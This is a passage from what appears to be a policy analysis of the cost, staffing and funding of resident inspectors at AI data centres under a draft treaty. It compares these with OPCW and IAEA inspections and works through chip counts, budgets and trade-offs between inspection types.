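Six people could keep two posts staffed around the clock on eight-hour shifts. The inspectorate would have 300 inspectors on site on any day, and would need 600 in total if each spent half the year there. That is twice the number of OPCW staff who worked on inspections in 2002. The new inspectors would also need to know enough about computer hardware to recognise tampering.

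The resident inspectors would cost €77 million a year, more than the OPCW's regular budget for 2021, if each inspector-day cost about €700. That rate is the lower estimate for the OPCW and covers only direct costs. At €5,000 per inspector-day, which includes a full share of training, planning and equipment, they would cost about €550 million a year.

Whether this is expensive depends on the size of the sites. The table uses the higher estimate, about €11 million a year per site, and converts euros to dollars at one to one.

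| H100s at the site | Price of the chips in 2025 | Yearly inspection cost as a share of that price |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 0.35 per cent |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 3.5 per cent |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 35 per cent |

Resident inspectors are affordable at very large sites but make little sense at small ones. A site just over the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have about $500,000 worth of chips, and the resident team would cost more than 20 times that every year. The draft tries to avoid this by letting the technical body require states to move their chips into fewer sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as the limit falls, because more people would be able to break the agreement.

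Fifty sites might not be enough, though. If each held 100,000 chips, they would hold 5 million of the roughly 20 million leading AI chips worldwide. Covering all 20 million would take about 200 sites of that size and 438,000 inspector-days a year. At that rate, inspectors would match the OPCW's 26-year total in under seven months.

Smaller teams would make staffing easier. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each American commercial nuclear power plant. Two inspectors at each of the 50 data centres would take 36,500 inspector-days a year, a third of the original figure. Two people could not staff even one post around the clock, so the agreement would have to rely on seals, cameras and sensors at night, as the OPCW did at Pueblo. The IAEA also relies heavily on equipment, including more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and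 other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

### Who would pay for an inspection with no end?

Under the draft, the members of the governing council, initially the United States and China, would fund the inspectorate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each possessor state instead had to pay for inspections of its own weapons. Sharing the cost avoids arguments over individual bills, but it makes the inspectorate very dependent on two governments. The council would have to adopt the budget by consensus, so either government could weaken the inspections by blocking the budget.

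Charging operators for inspections would give companies a reason to use fewer, larger sites. It would also spare taxpayers the cost of supervising a profitable business. The OPCW's trouble with late payments suggests collecting the fees before the year begins, perhaps as a condition for keeping the chips switched on. An inspectorate that depended on these fees might be reluctant to shut down a site that paid them, so the money should go into a common fund.

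Governments spend much less on checking AI. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* reports that the main US federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. The 50 resident teams would cost between five and 37 times the US body's budget.

Inspections with no end date are harder to keep funded. A government could regard the OPCW's resident teams as a temporary expense, even though destruction ran years late. Inspections at data centres would need money every year, including long after the public had lost interest, and a decade without violations might look like a reason to cut their budget.

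Budget cuts would probably fall on other inspections, as they did at the OPCW. Suppose the new inspectorate can afford 120,000 inspector-days a year and the treaty requires 109,500 of them for resident teams at the 50 sites. That leaves 10,500 for chip factories, short-notice inspections and searches for undeclared data centres. A 5 per cent budget cut would remove 6,000 inspector-days. Because none could come from the resident teams, the time left for the other work would fall by 57 per cent.

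That would be a bad trade, because resident inspectors can do very little about chips that a state has hidden. The treaty could set a minimum for other inspections and protect it as strongly as it protects the resident teams. It could also let the inspectorate reduce a team once the site's instruments had passed repeated tests, including attempts to make them give false readings. Cutting the teams from six to three would free 54,750 inspector-days a year, more than five times the number left for all other inspections in the example.
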